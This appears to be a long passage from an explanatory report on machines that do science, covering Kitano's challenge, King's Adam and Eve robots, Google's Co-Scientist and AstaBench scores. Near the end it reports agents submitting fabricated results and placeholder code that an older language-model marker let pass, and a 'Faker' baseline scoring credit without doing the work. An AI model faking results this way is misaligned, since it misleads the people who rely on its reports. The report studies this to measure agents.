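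A set of 24 genes has 2^24 subsets, or about 16.8 million. Takahashi and Yamanaka needed to test only a tiny fraction of these. Even a laboratory that discarded one gene per round and retested every remaining gene each time would need fewer than 300 tests to get from 24 genes to four. This shortcut assumes that the surplus genes do no serious harm and that no two genes can substitute for each other. If two could, removing either one would make no difference, and the researchers might discard both.

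The choice of candidates saved far more work. Four genes out of 20,000 can be combined in about 7 × 10^15 ways. A laboratory that tested a million combinations a day would need about 18 million years to try them all. Choosing four from the list of 24 gives only 10,626 combinations, which a robot could plausibly test in full.

So the example mostly supports having experts narrow the search. Two people chose the goal and used a good hypothesis about stem cells to reduce an impossible search to a small one, and a clever experimental design made it smaller still. Kitano seems to accept a similar division of labour for the middle stage of his plan, since he gives "find a way to turn cell type X into cell type Y" as a difficult but realistic instruction for a person to give the machine.

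The case does offer him some support, though. Because no gene worked alone, a search that tested genes one by one and kept only the promising ones would have found nothing. This is a small example of the over-the-horizon problem. The list of 24 may also have left out genes that would have worked as well or better. A machine that could test a few thousand candidates in large pools would still be pruning, but it would have a chance of finding those genes.

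### Programs that search for hypotheses

Programs built since 2021 provide a better test of Kitano's assumption than games do. The closest to an exploration-driven search is probably *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a language-model agent that looks for surprising results in sets of data without a question from its users. Its reward is Bayesian surprise, the amount by which the evidence changes a prior belief. It decides where to look next with Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that AlphaGo used. In the usual version, the program gives every branch of the search a score:

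average reward so far + C × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of visits to the point where the branches divide, and n is the number of visits to the given branch. The second term is larger for branches the program has visited less often, and the constant C sets the weight of this term. With C at zero, the program follows only branches that have already given good results, which is purely value-driven search. As C grows, the program spreads its effort more evenly.

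Given 500 evaluations on each of 21 datasets, the full method found more surprises than a greedy search with C at zero or a beam search, which keeps only the few best branches at each level. This is modest evidence for Kitano's claim that a search should not abandon weak leads too early. However, the reward was surprise, so the experiment doesn't show that the findings were important. The full method also still used reward to guide its search, balancing it against exploration.

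Kitano hoped that machines would generate hypotheses in an unbiased way, but a language model trained on human writing tends to start from what people have already thought of, and developers have to push it toward other ideas. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that designs experiments in machine learning. When its developers simply asked the model for the next hypothesis, it returned the most probable continuation, usually a small change to the learning rate, which controls how quickly a neural network adjusts during training. They got more variety by asking for several hypotheses with a probability for each and, deeper in the search, by requesting improbable ones.

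### Google's Co-Scientist

The best-known hypothesis generator is Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on the company's Gemini language model. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the problem much as Kitano does, as a search for "needle-in-a-haystack" ideas amid too much information, but the method differs from his. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a scientist first writes a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints, and the system then looks for hypotheses that are plausible, novel, testable and safe.

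One agent reads the literature and generates hypotheses, partly through simulated debates. Another reviews them and searches the web for evidence. A ranking agent then compares the hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner from each pair, in what Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* calls an "idea tournament". Other agents refine and combine the best hypotheses and return them to the tournament. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, like a chess player's, which rises after a win, and by more if the opponent was strong.

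Gottweis and colleagues measured these ratings across 203 research goals and found that hypotheses from later in a run scored higher than earlier ones, with no sign of levelling off. This suggests that longer searches help. But an Elo rating reflects only the judge's preferences, and here the judge was part of the system. Later hypotheses might win more debates without being more likely to be true.

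The team also asked biomedical experts to compare Co-Scientist with three other language models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The average across all four systems would be 2.5 if there were no ties, so its lead over a typical competitor was small. The experts rated its hypotheses 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the study is too small for reliable conclusions.

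The laboratory results are more persuasive. In the first test, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs, alone and in combination, that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose which proposals to test. Several of the drugs killed leukaemia cells selectively, at concentrations that patients could realistically receive. The tests used cells in a dish, and many drugs that pass this stage fail in people.

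In the second test, the system looked for new ways to treat liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. According to Google Cloud's promotional slides, *Accelerating Scientific Breakthroughs with AI* (2026), the system identified three epigenetic modifiers and suggested existing drugs that act on them. Epigenetic modifiers are molecules that control gene activity without changing the DNA sequence. Treatments aimed at the proposed targets reduced signs of fibrosis in miniature liver tissue grown from human cells.

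The third test dealt with pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by exploiting phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had worked out, but not yet published, how one family of these elements reaches so many different species. They asked Co-Scientist, and it proposed the same answer, that the elements attach to the tails of many kinds of phage. A phage's tail determines which bacteria it can enter.

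How new these ideas were is debatable. Co-Scientist's answer matched an unpublished result, so it was not copied whole from a paper, but part of it was already in print. José Penadés, who led the bacterial research with Tiago Costa and is also an author of the Co-Scientist paper, had reported with colleagues in 2023 that these elements spread by taking phage tails. The remaining step was to see that tails from different phages would explain the wide range of hosts. The leukaemia test started from a finite list of approved drugs, many of which other researchers had already studied in cancer, so the novelty lies in the pairing of drug and disease.

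A new combination of published facts can still be a discovery. King recalls that in 1986 Don Swanson connected papers on fish oil and blood viscosity with papers on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no publication had linked the oil to the disease. Co-Scientist does this on a much larger scale. It is well suited to finding connections the literature already implies, but less suited to the areas Kitano most wants to explore, where little has been published.

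Co-Scientist is also a value-driven system. It concentrates its computing power on the hypotheses that look best and drops the rest, and experts choose which of the remaining ones to test. Nature Asia (2026) reports that Google's team and another team, which published a similar system on the same day, both intend to always keep a scientist involved. These results support Kitano's view that machines can usefully search for hypotheses, but they provide little evidence for his stronger claim that quantity can replace judgement.

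### From billions of hypotheses to millions of experiments

Kitano has kept to his thesis as these systems have appeared. In his October 2025 interview with Observer, he said that AI was most likely to earn a Nobel Prize in physiology or medicine, chemistry or physics, but that "we are in the early stage of the game". He said that generating hypotheses on a large scale and testing them with fully automated robots were still formidable problems. He was untroubled by sceptics, who had also doubted RoboCup. He said he would count it as a win if the Nobel committee made a rule to check whether a candidate was human.

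The web page for Kitano's TED talk gives the scale he has in mind: trillions of data points, billions of hypotheses, millions of experiments and thousands of discoveries. It also says that much of biology remains unexamined, and claims without citing a source that more than 16,000 human genes have no publications. That would be most protein-coding genes, so the figure is either wrong or includes other kinds of gene. The general point that researchers concentrate on a small number of well-known genes is more plausible.

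Taken at face value, the numbers in the talk mean that the machine could run about one experiment for every thousand hypotheses. Some experiments could test many hypotheses at once, and the machine could reject other hypotheses by checking them against existing data. It would still need a way to decide which of the rest are worth testing, even with a laboratory that runs day and night.

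## The view of King and Gil: machines that reason about which experiment to run

Ross King was working on how a machine should choose its experiments more than a decade before Kitano proposed the challenge. His machines, which he calls robot scientists, combine software that forms hypotheses with laboratory robots that test them. They look for experiments that will distinguish between rival explanations at a low cost. Yolanda Gil, the University of Southern California computer scientist who spoke at the Kobe workshop, also wants machines to assess their own reasoning and change it when it fails.

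King's aim also differs slightly from Kitano's. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, King writes that one of his main motives is to understand science better, and he quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." King wants to build the scientific method into a machine, while Kitano hopes for an alternative form of science that need not resemble human science.

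### How Adam worked

King's team commissioned Adam at the end of 2005 to study baker's yeast. Biologists knew of many chemical reactions in yeast without knowing which genes encode the enzymes, the proteins that make the reactions happen. Adam's task was to find the genes for these "orphan" enzymes. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, and Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe the cycle:

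1. The software held a model of yeast metabolism as a set of logical statements about roughly 1,200 genes and 800 chemical compounds. It searched the model for enzymes with no known gene.
2. It looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis, for example that the gene YER152C encodes a particular enzyme.
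3. It deduced what should happen if the hypothesis was true. Usually this was that yeast without the gene would grow differently after the robot added a certain nutrient.
4. It planned a comparison of normal yeast and yeast without the gene, each with and without the nutrient. The robot took the strains from a freezer, grew them in small wells and measured their growth at least every half hour. It could start over a thousand experiments a day, each lasting up to five days.
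5. The software fitted curves to the measurements, tested whether the differences were larger than chance would produce, and used the results to update the model.

People restocked the machine and removed its waste, but did not have to form hypotheses or plan individual experiments. The hardware could run alone for a few days, though the team advised keeping a technician nearby.

### Choosing between experiments

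Growth experiments are well suited to this kind of reasoning because cells make many nutrients in stages. Suppose yeast makes an essential amino acid in eight steps, each with its own enzyme, and a strain lacks the gene for one of the enzymes. The strain can't grow unaided, and at first each step is equally likely to be the broken one. If the robot feeds the strain the product of step 4, it will grow if the fault is in steps 1 to 4, because the later steps still work, but not if the fault is in steps 5 to 8. The product of step 1 restores growth only if step 1 is broken.

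Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design for uncovering biological networks*, explain how to compare such tests by their entropy, which measures how much information a result should provide on average. For a test with two possible results it is:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of growth. Testing the product of step 4 splits the hypotheses four and four, so p is 1/2 and the test yields 1 bit. Testing the product of step 1 separates one hypothesis from the other seven, so p is 1/8 and the test yields only about 0.54 bits. Eight equally likely hypotheses represent 3 bits of uncertainty, so three even splits always find the fault. Checking the steps one at a time takes 4.4 tests on average and as many as seven.

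Prices can change the best choice. Suppose the product of step 4 costs 100 units and every other compound costs 10. Testing the product of step 4 first splits the hypotheses evenly but costs 120 units in total, because two 10-unit tests must follow. Testing the product of step 3 first splits them into groups of three and five, which yields 0.95 bits for a tenth of the price. The machine then needs the expensive compound only to tell a fault in step 4 from one in step 5, which is necessary a quarter of the time. With sensible choices after the first test, the average total falls to about 54 units.

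To find the cheapest plan for certain, a machine would have to work through every possible sequence of experiments and results, which quickly becomes impractical. King's team used an estimate instead:

expected cost ≈ C + A × [p × J₁ + (1 − p) × J₂]

C is the cost of the experiment being considered, A is the average cost of the others, and p is the probability of a positive result. J₁ and J₂ estimate how many more experiments the machine will need after a positive or a negative result, based on the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses. For instance, singling out a hypothesis with a probability of 1/8 takes about three yes-or-no results.

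Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison outline the loop. The program works out what each hypothesis predicts for each experiment, runs the experiment with the lowest expected cost, and repeats until one hypothesis remains. It may consider only a sample of the experiments and hypotheses.

### The cost comparison of 2004

In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), King, Whelan and colleagues tested this method on genes whose functions biologists already knew, using a semi-automated robot that preceded Adam. According to the *Supporting Online Material* for the 2009 paper, Adam later repeated the experiments with full automation.

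In Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot had eight yeast strains, each missing one gene, and nine compounds to feed them singly or in pairs. Running all 360 possible experiments would have taken more than 180 days. In simulations, well-chosen experiments revealed the functions of most of the genes in five rounds, or about ten days.

In the laboratory, letting the robot choose experiments cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest one available, and a hundredth as much as picking at random. The robot did about as well as graduate students in computer science and biology.

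The hundredfold saving is less impressive than it sounds. The compounds had relative costs from 10 to 9,375, and the most expensive would appear in a fifth of randomly chosen experiments. If a pair costs as much as its two compounds combined, that one compound accounts for nearly 90 per cent of the average cost of a random experiment, and a simple rule to avoid it would capture much of the saving. The threefold advantage over the cheapest-first strategy is better evidence that the reasoning helped.

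The costs also covered only materials. Papello reported in *Meet the scientist robot* that the machine worked more cheaply than human scientists. But in 2010 Sparkes and colleagues, including King, did not yet consider their robots cost-effective once they counted purchase and maintenance.

Choosing experiments well could not make up for missing materials either. For five of the eight genes, several enzymes remained possible because the robot lacked the compounds to tell them apart.

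### What Adam discovered

In the 2009 study, Adam investigated genes whose functions were uncertain. It formed and tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 orphan enzymes. Twelve hypotheses with no previous evidence passed the usual statistical threshold, meaning that chance alone would give such a result less than 5 per cent of the time.

Six other hypotheses already had strong support in the literature that was missing from Adam's database, so they served as an accidental check on the method. Adam's experiments confirmed five of the six. The team then tested three genes by hand, purifying their proteins and measuring the reaction directly. All three encoded the predicted enzyme, but one was among the six with earlier evidence, so this check covered only two of the twelve new findings. Those two had some of the weakest statistical support of the twelve, which makes the others more likely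 to be right.

King, Rowland and colleagues called the new knowledge modest but not trivial, and thought the three genes might solve a 50-year-old puzzle. They also considered an objection that goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that a computing machine can't originate anything. On this view, Adam's findings were already implicit in what people had given it. The findings did follow from the data and the method, but nobody had drawn those conclusions before.

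Adam also made a mistake. It predicted that the gene YIL033C encodes an enzyme called glutaminase, and experiments with 11 compounds seemed to confirm this. But the gene was already known to encode part of a protein that regulates much of metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern, though the gene may do both jobs. Adam's model contained no regulation of this kind, so Adam could not include this explanation among its hypotheses. The calculation with eight broken steps has the same weakness, because it works only if the true explanation is on the list.

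The discoveries are not strong evidence for King's method of choosing experiments, because they came from testing all 20 hypotheses on a short list. The method saved money on a task with known answers. Kitano even cites Adam and Eve as machines that made exhaustive testing possible.

### Eve and the malaria parasite

King's team commissioned the second robot, Eve, in early 2009 to look for drugs. The team designed Eve to stop screening once it had found enough promising compounds, whereas companies often screen every compound in a large collection. Eve would retest the promising compounds at several concentrations to remove false positives, then learn which features of their chemical structure correlated with success. It would use those features to predict which untested compounds might work, test them, and repeat the cycle.

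Sparkes and colleagues planned to start with a collection of 14,400 varied compounds. Eve could screen more than 10,000 a day, so it could have tested the whole collection in under two days, and careful selection would have saved little time. Careful selection would matter more in the pharmaceutical industry, where a collection can contain millions of compounds, or when each test uses scarce material.

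*Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* credits Eve with finding new drug candidates against *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria. The best known is TNP-470, which other researchers had developed as a cancer drug to stop tumours growing new blood vessels. Eve's tests showed that it also blocks dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme the parasite needs to make DNA. Older malaria drugs attack the same enzyme, so Eve had found a new use for an existing compound rather than a new way to fight malaria. Testing whether the drug is safe and effective in patients would still take years.

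In his 2026 survey, King describes Adam as the ancestor of AI Scientists, because it tested explicit hypotheses, and Eve as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories, which automatically select, run and analyse experiments within a domain that people set. These laboratories can find a better drug or material without explaining why it is better.

### Kitano's objection

Kitano admires the two robots as pioneers but considers them automated rather than autonomous. He points out that each suited only one type of problem. He places both at an early stage of his plan, when machines carry out complex tasks as instructed.

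The history of the project supports him. According to the University of Cambridge, the biologists Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir helped build Adam's model of yeast and designed the basic format of its experiments, including the growth conditions. They also worked out why scientists had failed to find the genes before.

Sparkes and colleagues answered a similar complaint, that "laboratory assistant" would be a better name than "robot scientist". They admitted that the robots did not work independently, but replied that assistants don't usually form hypotheses, choose the experiments and interpret the results. They are right on this narrower point, since Adam made decisions that people make when they use a conventional laboratory robot. But Adam could not choose or change the question it worked on. King's own scale of autonomy has a middle level for systems that run a closed loop on a question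 set by people, and Adam fits it well. The disagreement is mostly about how many of the decisions a machine must make to count as autonomous.

### King's case for integration

King published his survey in August 2026, when language models could do far more than Adam's software. He argues that machines can already do the individual parts of science, such as reading papers, proposing hypotheses, choosing experiments and analysing data, and that the remaining problem is to make these parts work together. He also concedes that no system yet matches the breadth and independence of a first-rate human scientist.

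Integration is difficult because an error at any stage can spoil the rest. A simulation may use the wrong model, or a robot may receive the right command and drop the plate. If a cycle has ten stages, each works 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the whole cycle succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time. King therefore wants every claim recorded with the evidence and reasoning behind it, so that people or other programs can find the faulty stage.

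He considers science a favourable field for AI partly because "nature is honest". An opponent in business or war may try to mislead the machine, but the physical world does not. This helps when a robot runs an experiment, but much of what an AI Scientist learns would come from published papers, which Kitano considers unreliable. Experimental results can also be misleading, as when an unmeasured factor causes two things to occur together.

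King's second reason is that a scientific problem has a limited context, so a machine doesn't need to know about the rest of the world. Adam's error with YIL033C is a counterexample from his own laboratory. The missing fact was about yeast, but it was outside the part of yeast biology that the team had modeled.

### What language models need beside them

In the 1980s, companies and researchers built expert systems, programs that reasoned from facts and rules supplied by specialists. The programs' conclusions were easy to check, but writing down everything a specialist knew was slow and expensive. King sees language models as the answer to this problem. A language model can now read papers and translate their claims into formal statements for other software to check, which he thinks makes it possible to produce "certified scientific knowledge" at scale.

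That seems too optimistic. A logic program can catch a statement that contradicts the others, but a language model might misread a paper and record that a protein activates a gene that it actually suppresses. If nothing else in the database mentions the gene, the error will pass the check. King's procedure sends unresolved claims to people or to the laboratory, but it would first have to flag this one as doubtful.

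King would use three older forms of reasoning alongside the language model. Logic derives the consequences of a hypothesis and exposes contradictions. Probability expresses how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis. If a result has a 90 per cent chance under one hypothesis and a 10 per cent chance under its rival, observing it multiplies the odds of the first over the second by nine.

Causal reasoning distinguishes observing that two things occur together from changing one to see whether the other changes. A gene might be unusually active in tumours because it drives the cancer or because the cancer activates it. Measurements of tumours alone may fit both explanations, but an experiment that switches the gene off can show which is right.

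Some of the best evidence for such combinations comes from mathematics and physics. King cites AI-Descartes, a program that looks for equations that fit data and then uses logic to check whether they follow from established theory. By contrast, on a benchmark of equations altered so that language models could not recall them, the best systems found fewer than half of them exactly. These examples support adding a checker to a language model, but stating the axioms of a physical theory is much easier than writing down everything relevant about a cell.

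King also recognises that scientists rarely have the true model among their candidates, so the probabilities may settle on the least inaccurate one. A machine should therefore check how well its most probable hypothesis predicts the data, not only whether it beats the others, and treat repeated failures as a sign that the list of candidates is incomplete.

### Gil and reasoning about reasoning

Gil calls this kind of self-examination meta-reasoning. A system with this ability evaluates and adjusts its own reasoning. In the yeast example, the machine uses ordinary reasoning to choose the next compound to feed the strain. With meta-reasoning, it might find that no single broken step can explain the results so far, and decide to consider two faults, question its measurements or try another type of experiment. In the *Nature* report that Scientific American reprinted, Gil connects meta-reasoning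 with judging which types of experiment will be most useful and revising theories in light of new findings.

DISK, her own group's software, does part of this, and Kitano lists it among the tools already available for the challenge. It takes a hypothesis from a user, finds relevant data and selects methods to analyse them. When new data arrive, it can repeat the analysis and revise its confidence in the hypothesis. A person still supplies the general strategies for testing each type of hypothesis, so DISK can apply and combine methods but does not invent them.

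Gil complains that language models have drawn attention away from such research. If this continues, she expects Nobel-worthy discoveries to remain distant, and she thinks a billion-dollar government programme for fundamental research would speed progress considerably. She has an interest in the matter, since she has long worked in the neglected area. King shares some of her concern, and said of a language model in the same article, "It doesn't even know what it's doing is science."

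But developers can also use language models for meta-reasoning. Google's Co-Scientist includes an agent that reads the reviews of the system's hypotheses, looks for recurring faults, and passes the lessons to the other agents. This is a limited form of what Gil wants, because the system adjusts its later work but people still set its overall procedure. Still, it suggests that some of the progress she hopes for could come from the research she thinks is getting too much attention.

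### Common ground with Kitano

King and Kitano agree on much of the design. Both want machines to run experiments in a closed loop, keep competing versions of scientific knowledge, and revise them as evidence arrives. Kitano also cites using machines to guide the choice of experiments as a useful way to sample the hypothesis space.

King and Kitano differ most over how much it matters to choose good questions. King lists the ability to identify questions that are important, not just tractable, among the strengths human scientists still have over machines. Kitano thinks a machine that tests enough hypotheses might not need this ability.

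How much King's methods could reduce the work of Kitano's search depends on whether the hypotheses are rival explanations or separate claims. In theory, 20 perfect yes-or-no experiments are enough to find the right one among a million rival explanations of a phenomenon, because each experiment can rule out half of those that remain. But many of the hypotheses Kitano would start with are separate claims, such as that a particular pair of proteins interacts, and a result for one pair may give no information about the next. If one in a thousand of a million pairs interacts, the theoretical minimum is about 11,400 tests. To get near that minimum, the machine would have to test many pairs together, which works only if they don't interfere with each other.

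## Doubts about whether, when and why to build such a machine

Kitano, King and Gil disagree about how a machine should do science, but all three think that one could eventually make major discoveries. Other researchers doubt that it could do so without human scientists, and some doubt that it would be good for science. Those who think it is possible differ by decades about when it will happen.

### Knowledge without experience

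Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts that AI can speed up research but thinks it is hype to say that a machine could replace human scientists and make a Nobel-worthy discovery by itself. According to Scientific American, he argues that people work out basic principles partly from living in the world, while AI systems learn about it only second-hand, through data. He therefore expects these systems to have trouble producing fresh questions.

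Two experiments support him. In one, a model learned to predict how a planet moves around a star without learning the physics behind the orbit. In the other, a program learned to find its way around New York City but couldn't produce an accurate map of the streets. Such gaps matter most when conditions change. Newton's law of gravitation also explains tides and falling apples, whereas a learned pattern of orbits may cover only orbits like those in the data.

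However, a machine can find a law without any experience of the world. King cites BACON, an early discovery program that rediscovered forms of several well-known laws by searching tables of measurements for ratios and products that stay constant. Such a search can find, for instance, that the square of a planet's year divided by the cube of its distance from the Sun is the same for every planet. The orbit experiment therefore seems to reveal a weakness in one way of training a model rather than a limit on all machines.

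BACON had an easier task than a scientist, though, because people had already decided which quantities to measure. Someone had to think of mass before anyone could relate it to force. King thinks the problem of how a machine could invent concepts its designers did not give it is still unsolved. This is close to what Kambhampati means by a fresh question.

Laboratory robots answer another part of the objection, because they get some of their information first-hand by running experiments. But Adam's only observations of yeast were growth curves, and King concedes that people are still better at the tacit side of experimental work, such as sensing that a sample looks wrong. Kambhampati also doubts that machines can offer new insights into human life, and experiments on yeast don't address that doubt. His argument is stronger against a language model that works from text alone than against a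 machine with a laboratory and a narrow question.

### Accidents and existing knowledge

Duncan Haldane, who shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Physics, raised two other doubts at a meeting of laureates in Dubai. *Nobel laureates in Dubai* (Kumar, 2026) quotes him as saying that current language models are "basically just telling you about stuff that's already known". Haldane added that the best discoveries are often accidental, and that it is "not at all clear" whether AI can make discoveries like that. Roger Kornberg, a chemistry laureate, agreed with the first point and called AI "limited by existing knowledge".

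Some of the evidence against that first point predates the meeting. By October 2025, James Zou's group at Stanford University had given a system a published paper and its data, and the system had found a pattern in dying immune cells that the paper's authors had not explored. More recently, OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that its latest model had helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. This is a company's claim about its own product, but if it is right, the model can't simply have repeated a published answer. Mathematics is a favourable case, because a proof doesn't require new observations.

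Kornberg also said that we understand less than 1 per cent of what there is to know about human biology. Nobody can measure that, but if he is even roughly right, his estimate also supports Kitano's case, because a machine that could run experiments in biology's unexplored areas would not have to rely on existing knowledge.

Haldane's point about accidents is harder to answer. An accident becomes a discovery only if someone notices it and follows it up, as Hideki Shirakawa did with the film that led to conducting plastics. Software can compare every measurement with its prediction, and it doesn't get bored or throw away a spoiled sample out of habit. But it can compare only what its instruments record. A robot that measures how fast yeast grows will not detect a change of colour in one of the wells. Better language models do little to solve this problem, because it depends on what the laboratory's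 instruments can detect and how much freedom the machine has to pursue something outside its task.

Accidents may also seem more important than they are. People remember the lucky ones, and no one counts the planned experiments that led to similar results or the accidents that wasted a month.

### The study of 57 agents

Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle bases his doubts on measurements. He and his colleagues tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 problems in *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025). The problems covered reading the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and completing whole research projects. Only 18 of the agents could attempt all four kinds.

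The 80 projects in the main test were all in computer science. In one, the agent had to find out whether prompts that work well for large language models also help smaller models classify text. The agent wrote the code, ran the experiment, analysed the results and produced a report. A language model then marked the work against a list of required steps, typically 10 to 15 per project.

The best agent, Asta Panda, completed on average about 70 per cent of the steps in a project, but it completed only about 1 per cent of the projects, probably one out of 80. Scientific American mistakenly describes the 70 per cent as the success rate on specific research tasks. Success on separate tasks varied widely. The best agents scored above 85 per cent on long questions about the literature, but none scored above 34 per cent on data analysis.

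Even the 70 per cent figure may overstate what the agents can do. The team included a baseline agent called Faker, which only pretends to do the research. It received credit for 39 per cent of the steps on the easier projects and 25 per cent on the harder ones, though it did not complete any project. The agents also received a detailed description of what to do, so the test put little weight on choosing a question or planning the work, and Downey's evidence is therefore about an easier job than the one Kitano has in mind.

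### How errors compound

The same compounding of errors that makes King's integration difficult explains most of the gap between 70 per cent and 1 per cent. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, an agent will complete all n steps with probability:

pⁿ

An agent with a 0.7 probability of succeeding at each step would complete about 3 per cent of 10-step projects, 1 per cent of 13-step projects and 0.5 per cent of 15-step projects. It would have to succeed at about 95 per cent of steps to complete half of its 13-step projects, and at about 99 per cent to complete nine out of ten.

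The steps of a real project depend on one another. An agent that fails to load the data will probably fail at the analysis too, so failures tend to cluster in the same projects. An agent could average 70 per cent of steps by completing 70 per cent of its projects and failing every step of the rest, or by missing three steps in every ten-step project and completing none. A 70 per cent average is therefore consistent with any completion rate from zero to 70 per cent.

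The share of steps an agent completes is only loosely connected to the number of projects it finishes. The second-best of Ai2's specialised project agents completed about 65 per cent of the steps, fewer than Asta Panda, but apparently finished three projects to Asta Panda's one. If a project's 13 steps were independent, it should have finished about 0.4 per cent of projects, but it finished nearly 4 per cent. These numbers are too small to show which agent is better.

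The formula also assumes that an agent never goes back to repeat a failed step, as a human researcher would after finding a mistake. If an agent that fails 30 per cent of the time could catch and repair half of its failures, its success rate per step would rise to 85 per cent, and it would complete about 12 per cent of 13-step projects. If it could catch and repair nine out of ten, it would complete about two-thirds. This is a good argument for Gil's meta-reasoning, because an agent that checks its own work improves its chance of success at every step.

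Scale Labs' 2026 benchmark *DrugDiscoveryBench*, which tests agents on the computer work involved in early drug research, suggests that a single bad decision can cause much of the trouble. The agents often dropped a constraint or skipped a step in long tasks. When the testers reran the unsolved tasks and supplied an expert's method, the number of tasks that at least one agent could solve rose to 80 out of 82. Many of the agents could evidently carry out the steps once they knew which to take. But a person had to provide the plan, and planning is a large part of what an AI Scientist is supposed to do.

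### Newer scores on the same test

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came first in Ai2's *AstaBench update* (30 April 2026), with 58 per cent across all four categories, compared with 53 per cent for the leader in 2025. On complete projects it beat its predecessor by 10.2 points, or 17 per cent, which implies a rise from about 60 to about 70 per cent of the steps.

That is progress, even though Asta Panda had already reached 70 per cent, because Asta Panda was built for such projects, whereas Ai2 ran the new models in a simple general-purpose loop called ReAct. The best model in that loop had scored only about 46 per cent on projects in 2025. The real improvement is probably larger than the scores suggest, because Ai2 has also switched to a stricter language model for the marking. However, the new marker belongs to the Claude family and might favour other Claude models.

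Ai2 has not published the share of projects that the new models finish. If steps succeeded independently, a model that completed 70 per cent of them would still finish about 1 per cent of 13-step projects. The institute concludes that there is "still far to go". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led on code and data analysis but did worse on whole projects, so skill at individual tasks does not guarantee that a model can complete a project. The gains are also expensive, as Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.54 per problem, about 62 per cent more than its predecessor.

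OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since April. The software company Vellum reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6 per cent on another test, Terminal-Bench Science, against 52.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. Vellum also notes that the highest score on the public leaderboard was only around 30 per cent, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable. Downey's 1 per cent is best read as a measurement of the agents of 2025. His broader point, that finishing a project is much harder than doing its parts, still holds for the first of the newer models.

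### Forecasts from 2030 to 2075

Kitano's 2050 date is a target rather than a forecast. King told *Nature* in October 2025 that AI systems would almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel Prizes. "The question is if it will take 50 years or 10," he said, which means between 2035 and 2075. By August 2026, King considered progress "ahead of schedule". He did not give a new date, but he was clearly more hopeful than when he had allowed for 2075.

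Sam Rodriques, chief executive of FutureHouse, a San Francisco laboratory that builds AI for science, gives the earliest date. He expects a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize "by 2030 at the latest". According to Scientific American, he divides AI in science into three waves. In the first, AI helps with particular tasks, which is how most scientists used it in 2025. In the second, it develops and evaluates its own hypotheses from papers and data. In the third, it asks its own questions and runs its own experiments.

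Rodriques's forecast leaves about five years for two transitions and a major breakthrough if the prizeworthy discovery is to come from the third wave. He names materials science and diseases such as Alzheimer's as the most promising areas. Researchers could test a new material fairly quickly, but doctors would need years of trials to find out whether an Alzheimer's drug works. A machine would have to find the drug very soon for anyone to know by 2030. Rodriques also has a professional interest in optimism, since his laboratory aims to build third-wave systems.

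The sceptics mostly avoid predicting dates. Downey said it was unclear how long it would take to overcome the limits his team had found, and Gil expects a long wait if language models continue to dominate research. At the 2026 meeting in Dubai, the medicine laureate Ardem Patapoutian said many people believe AI will be able to create ideas in the future, but he did not say when.

Ai2's scores allow a crude projection for a much smaller achievement. Between the original study and the update eight months later, the share of project steps failed by the best model in the ReAct loop fell from about 54 to about 30 per cent. If it kept falling by the same proportion every eight months, it would reach 5 per cent in early 2028. An agent could then finish about half of Ai2's 13-step projects, assuming that steps fail independently. Two measurements are a weak basis for a trend, especially because the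 marker changed. The projects are also short software studies whose questions people supplied, so an agent that finished half of them would be a useful research assistant but not yet capable of Nobel-level discoveries.

### The discovery and the award

Some of these forecasts are about a discovery and others are about a prize, which can come many years later. DeepMind's team published AlphaFold2 in 2021, and its leaders shared the chemistry prize in 2024, an unusually short wait. Haldane's 2016 prize rewarded theoretical work from the 1980s.

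In his 2021 article, Kitano writes of winning a Nobel Prize by 2050. The machine could make its discovery as late as 2047 if the prize followed as quickly as AlphaFold's did, but would have had to make it around 2020 if the prize took as long as Haldane's. It is more sensible to apply the deadline to the discovery, which Kitano allows by describing the prize as a symbol.

The delay also makes the forecasts hard to check. Bengt Nordén, the former chair of the chemistry committee, looks for work that is useful, has a large impact and opens the way to further understanding. Scientists can often judge these qualities only after others have built on the work. If a machine makes a great discovery in 2030, Rodriques may have to wait until 2040 or later for general agreement that he was right. An award to the machine itself would also require a rule change.

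### Producing more and understanding less

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri of Yale University and the psychologist Molly Crockett of Princeton University question whether scientists should want such machines. In a 2024 article, they argued that scientists who relied too heavily on AI were already introducing more errors. They also warned that AI could crowd out other approaches and reduce innovation, so that scientists "produce more but understand less". A more capable machine would not remove this worry and could make it worse, because people would have more reason to rely on it.

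Ai2's experience supports the point about errors. The institute replaced the language model that marks its projects because it was out of date, then re-scored the earlier results. The new model penalised fabricated results and placeholder code more reliably, so the old one had presumably let some of them through. A laboratory or journal that relies on a language model for checking might never get such a chance to find out what it had missed.

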